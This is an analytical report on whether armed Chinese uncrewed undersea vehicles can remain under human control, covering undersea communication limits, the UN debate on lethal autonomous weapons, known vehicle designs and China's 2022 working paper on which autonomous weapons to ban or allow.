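# Human control over armed Chinese uncrewed undersea vehicles and China's position on lethal autonomous weapons

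## Undersea vehicles, their communication links and the meanings of human control

An uncrewed undersea vehicle (UUV) is a submersible with no one aboard. It is steered by its own computer, a distant operator or both. Small UUVs, a few metres long, map the seabed and look for mines. Extra-large ones (XLUUVs) are roughly the size of a small submarine and can carry torpedoes, mines or large sensors. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Horowitz (2026) puts Australia's Ghost Shark at 12 metres long with a range of 1,600 kilometres, and the American Orca at 26 metres with a range of 12,000. At its listed speed of 15 kilometres an hour, the Orca would take 33 days to cover that range.

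Navies want uncrewed undersea vehicles because they cost less than crewed submarines, take less time to build and put no crew at risk. China is developing them in several sizes, some able to carry weapons. Chinese delegates at the United Nations have insisted for years that a weapon with autonomous functions can satisfy the law of war only if it always stays under human control. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) traces this position through their statements. The requirement is hard to meet with a submerged vehicle because nobody can contact it for much of a voyage.

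### In, on and out of the loop

Most UUVs steer themselves for most of a voyage, and few people object to that. The dispute is about who or what finds, chooses and attacks a target. Bonnie Docherty set out three degrees of human involvement in a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch, and her terms are still in use.

- **In the loop.** The weapon attacks only when a person tells it to. Remote control is the plainest case. A submarine crew that guides a torpedo down a wire is in the loop for as long as the wire holds.
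- **On the loop.** The weapon can choose and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can call it off. This is supervised autonomy. Many warships carry guns with such a mode, for shooting down missiles that arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot.
- **Out of the loop.** Once the weapon is active, no person takes part. A sea mine that explodes when it senses a passing hull has worked this way for generations, though states disagree on whether so simple a device belongs in a debate about autonomous weapons.

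Supervised weapons have caused much less alarm than unsupervised ones. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives several reasons. Existing supervised systems stand in a fixed place, so the user knows roughly where force will fall. The user is close by, notices when the surroundings change, and can switch the weapon off. The weapons also react only to simple kinds of target. A UUV on a month's patrol lacks the first two safeguards, because it moves and its operators may be a thousand kilometres away. A designer could still restrict it to simple kinds of target.

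Supervision depends not only on the weapon's design but also on whether someone knows what the weapon is doing, has time to react and has a working link at that moment. The same UUV could have a human in the loop while it trails a cable, on the loop while it has a mast above the surface, and out of the loop an hour later at 100 metres. Determining the degree of human control over an attack therefore requires knowing what link the vehicle had when it attacked.

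### Links through seawater

Horowitz calls undersea communication "notoriously difficult", and the difficulty starts with salt. Salt water conducts electricity. A radio wave that enters a conductor drives currents in it, and those currents drain the wave. Engineers measure the loss by skin depth, the distance over which the wave's strength falls to 37 percent of what it was. For ordinary seawater, and for all but the highest radio frequencies, the skin depth in metres is about

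δ ≈ 250 / √f

where f is the frequency in hertz. At 100 megahertz, in the band of FM radio, δ is 2.5 centimetres. At the frequencies of satellite phones it is about one centimetre, so a single metre of water wipes the signal out. Light does better, but even blue-green light, which travels farthest, carries data for some tens of metres at best. The satellite navigation and satellite data links that let an operator on land fly an armed drone over another continent stop at the surface of the sea.

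By the same formula, radio waves of lower frequency penetrate deeper. At 20 kilohertz, in the very-low-frequency (VLF) band, δ is 1.8 metres. A little under half a percent of the wave's strength remains ten metres down, and about one part in 76,000 remains at twenty metres. A powerful shore station can still get a message to those depths from across an ocean, but the band carries a few hundred bits a second at most. A 20-kilohertz wave is also 15 kilometres long, so an efficient transmitter needs an antenna far larger than any vehicle. A UUV can therefore receive VLF messages but cannot reply on the same band. Still lower frequencies reach deeper, but sending a few characters takes minutes.

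Sound is the one signal that travels far under water. It moves at about 1,500 metres a second, some 200,000 times slower than radio in air, so a message to a vehicle 30 kilometres away takes 20 seconds to arrive and the reply takes another 20. The sea absorbs roughly a fifth of a signal's power per kilometre at 10 kilohertz, and nearly all of it at 100 kilohertz. Long-range links therefore need low-pitched sound, which carries little data. Echoes from the surface and the bottom arrive late and blur the message, especially in shallow water. Layers of different temperature bend the sound and can leave a vehicle in a silent zone well inside the nominal range. A few kilobits a second over a few kilometres is good performance. Over tens of kilometres, the rate may drop to 100 bits a second or less, and the message may not arrive.

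The two remaining links don't send signals through the water. A vehicle can come up and raise a mast, or send up a tethered buoy, and then use radio and satellites as a ship does. It can also unroll a fibre-optic cable behind it, which carries ample data until the cable runs out or breaks.

Each link also makes the vehicle easier to find, and staying hidden is its main defence. The figures below are rough and vary considerably with sea conditions.

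| Link | Speed | Range | Direction | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1,500 m/s; from under 100 bits to a few kilobits a second | A few kilometres reliably, tens at low rates | Both ways | Sending gives away the sender's position to anyone listening nearby; receiving gives away nothing |
| VLF radio | Speed of light; up to a few hundred bits a second | Thousands of kilometres, but only the top 10 to 20 metres of water | Shore to vehicle only | Nothing by itself, but the vehicle must stay shallow or float an antenna |
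| Mast or buoy | Speed of light; kilobits to megabits a second | Worldwide by satellite | Both ways | Radar and cameras can spot the mast or buoy, and receivers can locate its transmissions |
| Fibre-optic cable | About two-thirds the speed of light; very high data rate | Tens of kilometres | Both ways | Almost nothing, but it ties the vehicle to a ship, a shore or a seabed station |

The content of a message matters as much as the link that carries it. An order to stop needs perhaps 100 bits, including a code to prove that it is genuine, and even a poor acoustic link can send that in a second or so. A person judging a target needs evidence, which takes far more data. A compressed photograph of 50 kilobytes holds 400,000 bits and would take 67 minutes to send at 100 bits a second, by which time the ship in the picture would be far away. With VLF alone, the vehicle cannot send evidence at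 all. A commander could still order it to call off an attack, but would not know whether it had found anything or received the order.

### The convention and its experts

Governments debate human control within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. In 2013 its members took up lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), roughly defined as weapons that identify, select and engage targets with no human intervention in those steps. Three informal meetings of experts followed, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and in 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The chair drafts a report after each session and the states adopt it by consensus (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so any one of the 128 parties can block an agreement.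 Any deal is therefore likely to rest on the lowest common denominator, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The review conference of November 2026 ended in such a compromise. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The parties pledged to develop new rules within two years and left open whether those rules would be legally binding, according to Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*.

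The GGE did agree on a description of the weapons in its report of 4 September 2026. It covers a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that the description depends on what a weapon can do. On a literal reading, then, a UUV that can attack by itself when out of contact falls under the description even if its operators intend to supervise every attack. Telling the vehicle beforehand what to look for would not clearly exclude it either. A CCW GGE (2025) draft, which the September report has replaced, explicitly said that a weapon stays within the description even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

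Meeting the description does not make a weapon illegal. The same report calls for human judgement and control, but states agree less on this. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the affirmation that compliance with international law requires both. It also lists text that certain states, among them Russia and the United States, weakened or removed in the last round, including every reference to predictability and reliability. Those references would have mattered a good deal for a weapon that nobody can correct after launch. The following week the parties met to prepare the review conference. The machine-made transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, shows the Austrian delegate demanding that humans always remain in control. The Russian delegate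 also called human control important, but said that each state should decide its forms and methods for itself. Both governments had accepted the same report. A navy that programs a UUV, launches it and hears nothing from it for a day would not meet Austria's standard but could meet Russia's.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

Older law applies whatever the GGE agrees. Three duties bind the people who plan, order or carry out an attack, with any weapon.

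Distinction means attacking only military targets, so an attacker must be able to tell a frigate from a hospital ship or a fishing boat that is only fishing.

Even when the target is lawful, proportionality requires the attacker to weigh the expected civilian deaths and damage against the expected military advantage, and to hold back if the harm would be excessive. Sinking a supply ship may be lawful in open water but unlawful beside a crowded ferry, so a sensor that recognises the ship perfectly is not enough to determine whether the attack is lawful.

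Precaution means taking practicable steps to protect civilians by checking what the target is, choosing the weapon and timing carefully, and cancelling or suspending an attack when it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The duty to cancel or suspend continues after the order to attack, so it presumes that someone is still receiving information and can act on it.

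Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties more fully than any other treaty, and the Lieber Institute notes that China is a party. The protocol's rules on attacks mainly protect civilians on land. For attacks by ships on other ships, states rely on customary law, which a group of lawyers and naval officers restated in the San Remo Manual of 1994. The manual contains the same three duties, including the duty to cancel or suspend an attack.

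### Control at all times, contact now and then

A UUV with the Orca's speed that raises its mast once every twelve hours can travel 180 kilometres between contacts. If its commander learns two hours after a contact that a ship carrying evacuees has entered the patrol area, the commander cannot send an order to call off an attack for another ten hours, unless the vehicle is shallow enough to receive VLF signals.

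China's stated rule leaves little room for such a gap. Beijing would ban only autonomous weapons that have five characteristics at once, and says that acceptable ones must always be under human control and open to suspension at any time. Read strictly, "at any time" excludes any weapon that its operator cannot reach, including a UUV that deliberately dives out of contact to hide. A UUV that stays shallow or keeps its mast up can remain in contact, but it loses the concealment that made it worth sending. American policy raises a similar problem. Under the Pentagon's directive, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) summarises it, a weapon that cannot stay within its commander's intentions must either end the engagement or get further input from an operator, but a UUV at a depth of 100 metres usually cannot get that input.

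A navy that wants to keep a vehicle hidden and still have a person decide on an attack must therefore make much of that decision before launch. The person gives permission in advance and limits it by area and time, by type of target, or by keeping some means of stopping the attack later. How far these limits can satisfy the three legal duties depends on the vehicle, its sensors and its orders, and there is little public information about any of these for the Chinese vehicles.

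## What is known of China's armed undersea vehicles

Most public knowledge of China's large undersea vehicles comes from parades, trade fairs and satellite photographs. The closest thing to an official description of an armed one is the commentary at a military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, which called the AJX002 an uncrewed minelaying system. Naval News' *China's New Giant Underwater Drone Increases Naval Mine Threat Around Taiwan* gives the Chinese term and reports that the commentators also spoke of "covert emplacement for blockade". The evidence for vehicles that fire torpedoes is a sales exhibit, a shipbuilder's product card and inference from photographs.

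| Vehicle | Length | Range | Payload | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSU-001 | 5 m | No figure | Sensors, perhaps a few mines | Parade of 2019; analysts infer the payload |
| UUV-300 | 11.5 m | About 830 km | Lightweight torpedoes, mines, smaller UUVs | The seller's exhibit and video |
| AJX002 | 18 to 20 m | About 1,850 km | Mines | Official commentary for the mines, analysts' estimates for the rest |
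| HSU100 | 15 to 20 m | No figure | Sensors; no weapon shown | Parade of 2025; analysts' estimates |
| Two unnamed designs | 35 to 45 m | Up to 18,500 km | Perhaps torpedoes, mines or smaller UUVs | Satellite images, and a product card that may describe them |

Much of this information comes from H. I. Sutton, a naval analyst who runs the site Covert Shores and writes for Naval News. Horowitz's testimony to the congressional commission cites Sutton's articles, as does *Uncrewed and Undersea* (Sullivan 2026), a white paper on the Chinese fleet. When all three give the same figure, it often comes from a single estimate.

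### The HSU-001 and the export UUV-300

China first showed the HSU-001 at a parade in 2019. It has two folding masts, one for cameras and sensors and one for communications. Horowitz thinks it is too small for underwater combat unless the navy uses it for one-way attacks, though it might lay a few mines. Sullivan reports that Chinese analysts think it could carry torpedoes and mines outside the hull. Neither Horowitz nor Sullivan describes anyone seeing an armed HSU-001.

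The UUV-300 is an export design that Poly Technologies, a Chinese arms exporter, offers with torpedoes. The company showed a model at the Defence Services Asia (DSA) fair in Kuala Lumpur in May 2024. Naval News' *DSA 2024* (2024) describes two versions, the UUV300CB, which scouts and lays mines, and the UUV300CD, which has torpedo launchers on both sides. Covert Shores' *China Reveals Another New Armed XLUUV* (2024) estimates that it can carry up to four lightweight torpedoes. The company's graphics also show it launching a missile, which Covert Shores suspects is only marketing.

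Reports from the fair give different figures. Naval News gives a weight of 50 tonnes and a range of 450 nautical miles (about 830 kilometres) at 5 knots, a voyage of 90 hours. Kumar (2024), in *DSA 2024* for the defence publisher Janes, gives 11 tonnes and 350 kilometres at 12 knots. Army Recognition's *DSA 2024* (2024) gives the torpedo version a length of 28 metres, more than twice that in the other accounts. The 50-tonne figure is hard to believe because a submerged vehicle has to weigh about as much as the water it displaces, and a plain cylinder with the stated length and diameter displaces about 24 tonnes of seawater.

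The exhibit included a promotional video, which is the most detailed public picture of how a Chinese seller imagines such a vehicle attacking. According to Naval News, the video shows a helicopter finding an enemy submarine with its sonar. The UUV goes to the spot, confirms the contact with its own passive sonar (which only listens) and fires two torpedoes. It then receives orders to scout an enemy base, where it sinks a patrol boat. Naval News describes an order between the two missions but no person approving either attack. Kumar reports that the vehicle has satellite, UHF radio and acoustic links for contact with operators, and a control post in a shipping container. Because the video is sales material, it is poor evidence of how any navy would use the vehicle.

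Poly's staff told both outlets that the vehicle was still in development. A year later, a photograph surfaced of a vehicle of similar size, wrapped in tarpaulin, on a truck in a Chinese city. Naval News' *Candid Image Gives First Evidence Of China's Secretive Armed Underwater Drone* describes it as possibly a UUV-300 and likely armed, but the tarpaulin would hide any weapon. Covert Shores suggests that the UUV-300 may derive from a prototype that the Chinese navy turned down. If so, China does not itself use the best-documented torpedo vehicle.

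### The vehicles in the 2025 parade

Sources disagree slightly about the size of the AJX002 and more seriously about its role. Horowitz gives its length as 17 metres in one passage and 18 to 20 in another. Covert Shores' *China Is About To Go Public On Its Massive XLUUV Programme* estimates 18 to 20 metres by comparing the vehicle with the tank transporter that towed it, whose dimensions are known. Sutton's estimate of the range is rougher. He assumed that batteries fill about half the hull and compared the AJX002 with a Norwegian vehicle of similar diameter and half the length, which has a claimed range of 1,200 nautical miles. He concluded that the AJX002 could travel about 1,000 nautical miles, and possibly much more.

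Before the parade, Covert Shores called the vehicle's role unclear and guessed that it was a mine that swims to its own position. Janes' *Chinese military parade highlights rapid progress towards modernisation* (2025), dated the day before the parade, listed its roles as reconnaissance, minelaying, anti-submarine warfare and perhaps strikes. The official commentary then gave its role as minelaying. Almost six months later, Horowitz still considered torpedoes and surveillance equipment possible. The commentary deserves more weight because it fits the vehicle's visible features. Naval News found a small sonar in the nose for avoiding obstacles, no sonar along the sides, and a dome that is probably an antenna for use at the surface. With so few sensors, the vehicle could hardly find and identify a ship.

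The AJX002 therefore probably does not choose targets. It lays mines, which then react to passing ships. Some mines do this by releasing a torpedo. A possible payload labelled AQS003A also appeared in the parade, but Naval News could not tell whether it was a torpedo-releasing mine or a mine that rises by rocket.

Sources disagree about the limits of the AJX002's minelaying role. Sullivan cites a commentary in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that describes the vehicle as a threat to coastal facilities as well as ships. Naval News considers it too clumsy to work inside an enemy harbour because its turning circle is hundreds of metres and it cannot hover. An operator who cannot place mines precisely has less control over which ships encounter them.

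The second type in the parade, the HSU100, appears to be a reconnaissance vehicle. Naval News' *What The World Is About To Learn About China's Extra-Large Underwater Drones* (2025) estimated from rehearsal photographs that it was about as long as the AJX002 and twice as thick, while Sullivan puts it at 15 metres by 3. It has two masts and sonar along its flanks, so it could detect ships by sight and sound in a way that the AJX002 cannot. Sullivan concludes that China has not armed it, though his table lists anti-submarine warfare among its missions, which may mean finding submarines for other vessels to attack.

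### Two designs of about 40 metres

Satellite images first revealed large Chinese UUVs at Sanya, a naval base on Hainan island in the South China Sea. Naval News' *China's Secret Extra Large Submarine Drone Program Revealed* (2022) reports that two had been there since March or April 2021. In September 2025 the same outlet reported two far larger ones nearby. Its *China Moves Two Super-Sized 'XXL' Uncrewed Submarines To South China Sea* puts their length at 40 to 42 metres, the size of a small crewed submarine. Each has a floating dock that hides it in port and carries it out to sea for trials. The docks are also part of the argument that the vehicles have no crew, since steering a robot through a busy harbour is risky.

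The images show no weapons. Naval News infers a heavy armament from size alone, because a crewed submarine of that length typically carries eight large torpedoes and a vessel without a crew has more room. Sullivan finds little or no indication that China has armed either design.

The more specific claims seem to come from a product card. At the Zhuhai Airshow in November 2024, the state-owned China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC) displayed a model of an uncrewed submarine 38 to 43 metres long. The War Zone's *Giant Uncrewed Submarine Put Forward By Chinese Shipbuilder* (2024) reports that, according to the card, one version would carry 8 to 12 torpedoes or missiles launched from torpedo tubes, another 8 to 12 mines or small UUVs, and a third 6 to 8 divers. Top speed would be 20 knots. At 6 knots, the vessel could travel 10,000 nautical miles on the surface and up to 3,000 continuously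 under water.

Those figures have since appeared as facts about the vessels off Hainan. Horowitz gives the 40-metre designs a speed of 37 kilometres an hour and a range of 18,500 kilometres, and Asia Times reports an assessed range of roughly 18,520 kilometres. These match the shipbuilder's 20 knots and 10,000 nautical miles, so analysts have almost certainly applied its figures to vessels that merely resemble its model. The resemblance is good evidence that CSSC knows how to build such a vessel, but it does not establish what the vessels at Hainan carry.

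The underwater range on the card matters for human control because traveling 3,000 nautical miles at 6 knots would take nearly three weeks. CSSC lists satellite and acoustic links, so operators could reach the vessel when it raised its mast or came near an acoustic relay. The War Zone found it unclear how autonomous the vessel is meant to be.

Horowitz also says that at least one of the 40-metre designs appeared in the September 2025 parade, but this is probably a mistake. Naval News wrote later that month that Beijing had not publicly revealed these designs, and other accounts of the parade name only the AJX002 and the HSU100.

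### Sightings and statements in 2026

The newest evidence concerns ships that seem designed to carry the large vehicles. The Insider's *Китай построил первое в мире судно-носитель для беспилотных подводных лодок*, a Russian-language summary of a Naval News analysis, describes one in a Shanghai yard. It has a hangar for about four large UUVs and an open-bottomed dock with a cradle that could lower a vehicle into the sea. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Mothership Could Change Undersea Warfare* (2026) puts it at about 200 metres long but notes that few details are available. By 2 October 2026 a satellite had photographed a second ship at Guangzhou, about a third smaller but with the same layout, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc gấp rút hoàn thiện mẫu hạm tàu ngầm*, which relays The War Zone in Vietnamese. Observers infer the ships' purpose from their shape, which is reasonable. If they are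 right, China is spending heavily to send such vehicles far from its coast. The accounts do not cover how the ships would communicate with a vehicle after releasing it.

A different vessel, with three hulls and a displacement of about 900 tonnes, may carry 16 to 18 anti-ship missiles, an estimate based on the size of its two weapon bays. Báo Mới's *Bí ẩn tàu ngầm 3 thân không người lái* attributes this to Naval News and notes that the vessel may still be in trials.

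Yan Zheping, who directs work on uncrewed systems at Harbin Engineering University, a leading centre of submarine research, said this year that China's giant undersea vehicles give priority to regional security and defensive reconnaissance near the shore (VietTimes, *Siêu drone Trung Quốc khiến giới chuyên gia quốc phòng Mỹ*, relaying the South China Morning Post). He was answering American warnings about attacks on West Coast ports. Yan is a professor, not a spokesman for the navy, and "regional security" could well include a blockade of Taiwan. He also predicted that the next generation would make decisions fully autonomously. The underlying article, *Review of multidisciplinary design optimization and development for large-scale UUVs* (Yan, Zhang and Xu, 2026), treats autonomous control under poor observation and communication as a problem designers still face.

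### The firing test reported from 2010

The most striking claim about Chinese undersea autonomy predates all these vehicles. In July 2021 the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, published *China reveals secret programme of unmanned drone submarines dating back to 1990s*. The article described a paper by Liang Guolong and colleagues at Harbin Engineering University, which the university's journal had published the previous Friday after the military partly declassified the project.

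According to the newspaper, the researchers ran the test in 2010. They programmed a UUV to patrol a fixed route about 10 metres below the surface and placed a mock craft in the water that reproduced the noise of a submarine. When the UUV's sonar picked up the sound, the vehicle switched to a combat mode and began circling in a hexagonal pattern, pointing its sonar arrays at each source of sound in turn. It used software to filter out background noise and identify the target. It then fired a torpedo without a warhead, which hit the mock submarine. Liang's team called the test China's first attempt to simulate tracking and sinking a submarine "with the complete absence of humans in an open environment".

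The newspaper inferred from partial coordinates on a map in the paper that the location was off Fujian province, in or near the Taiwan Strait. It also reported Liang's plans for later vehicles that might hunt in groups and a variant that might wait on the seabed until a war began.

Doubts emerged within days. The War Zone's *China Tested An AI-Controlled Submarine-Hunting Underwater Drone A Decade Ago* reported them, including several from the journalist David Hambling, who had written about the story in Forbes. The paper was not on the journal's website at the time, so nobody could compare the newspaper's account with the original. Hambling thought a university was unlikely to handle even an unarmed torpedo in early tests, and suggested that the launch might have been a simulation. He also recalled that the same newspaper had reported on remarkable Chinese weapons, including a laser rifle,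 that never materialised.

The War Zone disagreed with parts of Hambling's argument. Harbin Engineering University began in 1953 as a military engineering institute and still has close ties to the armed forces, so a weapons test there would be less odd than Hambling supposed. A recently classified paper might also be missing from a public index for ordinary reasons. The capability is plausible too, since American engineers were already working on Hammerhead, a mine designed to wait on its own for months and then attack a submarine with a torpedo.

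Little of the story can be confirmed. Liang has worked on sonar for UUVs, and his university does military research, but the only source for the firing is one newspaper article. Neither Horowitz nor Sullivan mentions it, though it would have helped both their arguments. The article is best treated as an unverified report of a test that was technically possible.

Even if the article is accurate, it proves less than its headline suggests. A summary above the article credits the software with identifying the target's origin, while the text describes only an attempt to determine its nature. The difference matters in law because recognising a submarine by its noise does not show that it belongs to an enemy. The article mentions one decoy and one hit, but no failed runs and no friendly or neutral vessel that the software had to leave alone. It also does not mention whether the team could have stopped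 the attack. At a depth of 10 metres, the vehicle could have received a VLF signal from shore, so a person might have been able to veto the attack even if nobody gave the order to fire.

### Research on letting a vehicle decide to attack

Later Chinese publications are easier to trace. *Demand and Method Discussions for Intelligent Decisions of Torpedo Attacking* (2023), by Ma, Guo and colleagues at the Navy Submarine Academy in Qingdao, treats the decision to launch a torpedo as an essential step for an attack UUV. It proposes machine learning to handle uncertain sensor data and the need for quick decisions. Its stated aim is to inform future development, which suggests that the fleet did not already have this function, although officers do not necessarily publish what their own vessels can do.

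Cao, Shi and colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an built a computer model of a UUV's attack, from launch control and wire guidance to the search for the target and the strike (*Simulation of Anti-Submarine Warfare Model of Unmanned Undersea Vehicles*, 2025). The user enters the positions of both sides at the start. The simulation can therefore test how well a vehicle pursues a submarine, but not whether it can tell if the submarine is hostile.

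Sullivan infers from such work, and from Chinese research on recognising vessels by their sound, that China may expect its large vehicles to attack submarines autonomously. The research shows interest in that ability both inside and outside the navy, but not whether any Chinese commander has permission to use it.

### What China has not made public

Analysts often call the parade vehicles operational. Covert Shores inferred from the presence of five AJX002s that the type was in use, and argued that China has no record of showing fake equipment at parades. Sullivan counts eight operational vehicles, five AJX002s and three HSU100s. He regards the HSU100 as unarmed, so his count implies at most five armed vehicles, all of them minelayers. The parade is fair evidence that the vehicles are real and that the navy wants them, but weaker evidence that crews have trained with them or that they have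 laid live mines. The published accounts give no unit, commissioning date or patrol with live weapons.

Less is public about how the vehicles would fight. Photographs show masts, antennas and sonar arrays, but not how often a vehicle surfaces to report, what it does if a scheduled contact fails, or how the software that would classify ships works and what mistakes it makes. China has published no rules of engagement for these vehicles, the orders that set when and against whom they may use force. A photograph of an AJX002 on a trailer would not show whether it needs a fresh signal from headquarters before laying mines or can act on permission its commander gave a week earlier.

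### How much risk China would accept

With so little direct evidence, analysts rely on judgments about the Chinese navy's habits. Horowitz expects China to take the lead in fielding new undersea systems, partly because it has "higher risk tolerance for deploying imperfect systems". He says China fielded its anti-ship missiles without waiting to perfect them, and he expects it to do the same under water, where numbers can make up for quality. If he is right, China might send a vehicle to sea before its designers had solved target recognition and communication.

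The argument has gaps. Horowitz mentions the missiles in a single clause, without dates or failure rates, and calls his own conclusions "necessarily tentative" because public information is limited. China's speed also has other explanations, including one he names, the weakness of American industry. The US Navy planned to receive its first Orca by 2020 and five by 2025, but Sullivan reports that it had only one prototype, delivered in 2023, after spending about 885 million dollars. China could overtake a programme that late without taking unusual risks. Its own vehicles spent at least four years in trials at Sanya before the parade, and Covert Shores' *Chinese Navy (PLAN) Extra-Large & Extra-Extra-Large Underwater Vehicles* reports that the navy shelved some earlier prototypes. This looks more like testing before choosing than unusual risk-taking.

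The same Covert Shores overview holds that legal and ethical debates slow Western navies while China moves ahead. Western reluctance can be overstated, though, since the US Navy's 2021 budget request included money for an autonomous undersea weapon that large UUVs could carry, according to The War Zone. A navy willing to field an unreliable vehicle may still be unwilling to let it choose targets. A commander who expects frequent failures has good reason to restrict the vehicle to tasks where only the vehicle would be lost.

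## What China calls unacceptable and acceptable, and how it has voted

China has not published which decisions its navy leaves to undersea vehicles, but its diplomats have described what they think every state should allow. Their fullest account is the three-page *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which China submitted to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). It proposes that states ban one group of autonomous weapons by treaty and regulate the rest. The paper is a negotiating position, not an order to the Chinese armed forces, so it is evidence of what China would accept from others and only indirect evidence of what its commanders do.

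### Which weapons China wants to discuss

China first asks the GGE, in paragraphs 5 and 6, to concentrate on "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload", because the convention does not aim to ban all conventional weapons. China does not object to autonomy in itself. In paragraph 7 it says that autonomy is meant to make a force less dependent on people and better able to survive, and that the humanitarian problem lies in the killing chain, the steps from observing a target to attacking it. Its position therefore does not limit the autonomy of a drone that only gathers intelligence.

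China opposes a general ban on autonomy, even within the killing chain. It lists observation, orientation, decision and action as the main links, and argues in paragraph 9 that autonomy in some of these links does not necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate. For example, software might pick out a tank in a video feed while a person decides whether to fire at it. China adds that general prohibitions could weaken states' legitimate defence and even their right to use the same technology peacefully.

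In paragraph 8, China asks the GGE to distinguish between remote-controlled, automatic and autonomous weapons, between offensive and defensive weapons, and between weapons against equipment and weapons against people. It defines none of these terms. Engineers usually call a weapon automatic if it gives a fixed response to a fixed trigger, as a simple landmine does, and autonomous if it interprets its surroundings and chooses among several responses. The line between the two is blurred, which matters particularly for naval mines. China's "unacceptable" and "acceptable" categories cover only autonomous weapons, so a weapon that its owner classed as automatic would fall into neither.

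The distinction between weapons against equipment and weapons against people has a clearer moral purpose. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on autonomous systems that directly target humans. That ban would not cover a weapon that targets radars or ships, although a warship carries a hundred or more people. China says only that the distinctions would make the discussion more scientific and accurate, and does not ask for lighter rules for weapons against equipment. But paragraph 14 calls for "tiered and categorized regulation", and lighter rules for defensive weapons and weapons against equipment would be an obvious use of such tiers.

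### The five characteristics

Paragraph 11 lists the basic characteristics of an unacceptable system. The examples in the right-hand column do not come from China's paper.

| Characteristic | Meaning in the 2022 paper | A weapon or vehicle that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive charge, and the means to use it, to kill | An unarmed scout |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire process of carrying out a task | A missile that an operator steers for part of its flight |
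| Impossibility of termination | Once the operation has started, there is no way to end it | A drone that obeys an order to turn back |
| Indiscriminate killing | The device kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | A missile that attacks only radars |
| Evolution | The device learns from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond human expectations | A drone whose software stays fixed after testing |

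Lethality is the simplest, since it does little more than establish that the object is a weapon.

Whether a weapon is autonomous in China's sense depends on when its task begins. Somebody always launches a weapon, so if the launch order were part of the task, no weapon would be free of human intervention for the entire process. China presumably defines the task more narrowly. Paragraph 7 mentions missions "assigned by human beings", which suggests that the task begins after the assignment. On that reading, a weapon has China's kind of autonomy if nobody intervenes between the order and the end of the mission, however carefully someone prepared the order.

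Impossibility of termination overlaps with autonomy but is harder to meet, because an operator may leave an autonomous weapon alone for a whole mission and still be able to stop it. China does not explain what counts as a way to terminate. Under a strict reading, it is unclear whether a timer that disarms the weapon after six hours would count, since it ends the operation without anyone's decision, or whether a stop command would count if the weapon cannot receive it.

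Few weapons would meet the description of indiscriminate killing. A device that attacks "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" would fire on its own side, so commanders have little reason to want one. The duty of distinction already forbids the use of such weapons, but a ban limited to them could still be worth having if it also stopped states from building them.

Evolution is hard to test for. Most modern recognition software learns from examples, but engineers normally train it ashore and then freeze it. Such software may make surprising mistakes, yet it lacks this characteristic because it doesn't learn during the mission. A weapon that keeps learning meets the description only if it develops "in a degree exceeding human expectations", which its designers cannot know beforehand. An inspector would need a test of what the software can change, and China offers none. China acknowledges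 the difficulty in paragraph 12, which encourages more specific criteria for evaluating autonomy and evolution.

### "Not limited to" and "all of the five"

Paragraph 11 says the characteristics of unacceptable systems "should include but not limited to" the five. Paragraph 12 says systems with "all of the five characteristics" clearly carry significant humanitarian risks, and that states could work towards a legal instrument to prohibit them. The two paragraphs are hard to reconcile because paragraph 11 leaves the list open, while paragraph 12 discusses prohibiting systems that have all five.

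"Not limited to" can mean that states may add a sixth requirement, which would make the banned group even smaller. It can also mean that the five characteristics are examples and that a weapon might be unacceptable for some other reason, which would make the group larger. Paragraph 12 does not resolve this ambiguity. It calls for a ban on weapons with all five characteristics but does not address weapons with only four, and the paper never explicitly states that a weapon must have all five to be banned.

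Most readers treat the criteria as necessary anyway. The Lieber Institute calls them cumulative and concludes that a weapon lacking any one of them may incorporate autonomy as long as people have some appropriate involvement. This fairly describes what China is asking other states to ban, because China proposes no other prohibition. Leaving lethality aside, a weapon can have or lack each of the other four characteristics. That makes 16 combinations, of which the proposed ban covers one. Several of the 16 make no practical sense, but the ban is plainly narrow.

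The cumulative reading explains less well what China permits, because paragraph 13 sets a separate test for acceptable systems. They may be highly autonomous but "are always under human control", and people must be able to suspend them at any time. Suppose a drone circles over an area and dives on any radar it detects, which is roughly how the Israeli Harpy that China bought in the 1990s works. If the drone has no radio link, it is lethal, nobody intervenes after launch and nobody can stop it. But it attacks only radars and learns nothing, so it has three of the five characteristics and the ban does not cover it. It also fails the test for acceptable systems, because nobody can suspend it.

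Paragraph 10 proposes that states classify autonomous weapons as either unacceptable or acceptable, but the drone fits neither category. China could ban it by relying on the words "not limited to" and treating the lack of any means of suspension as sufficient reason. Alternatively, it could accept every weapon the ban does not cover, which would make "always under human control" an aspiration rather than a condition. The 2022 paper does not settle which approach applies, and much of the dispute about how strict China's position is depends on this question.

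### What acceptable systems must do

In paragraph 13, "always under human control" means that people can use the weapon in a "secure, credible, reliable and manageable manner" and can suspend it at any time, and that the weapon complies with basic principles such as distinction, proportionality and precaution.

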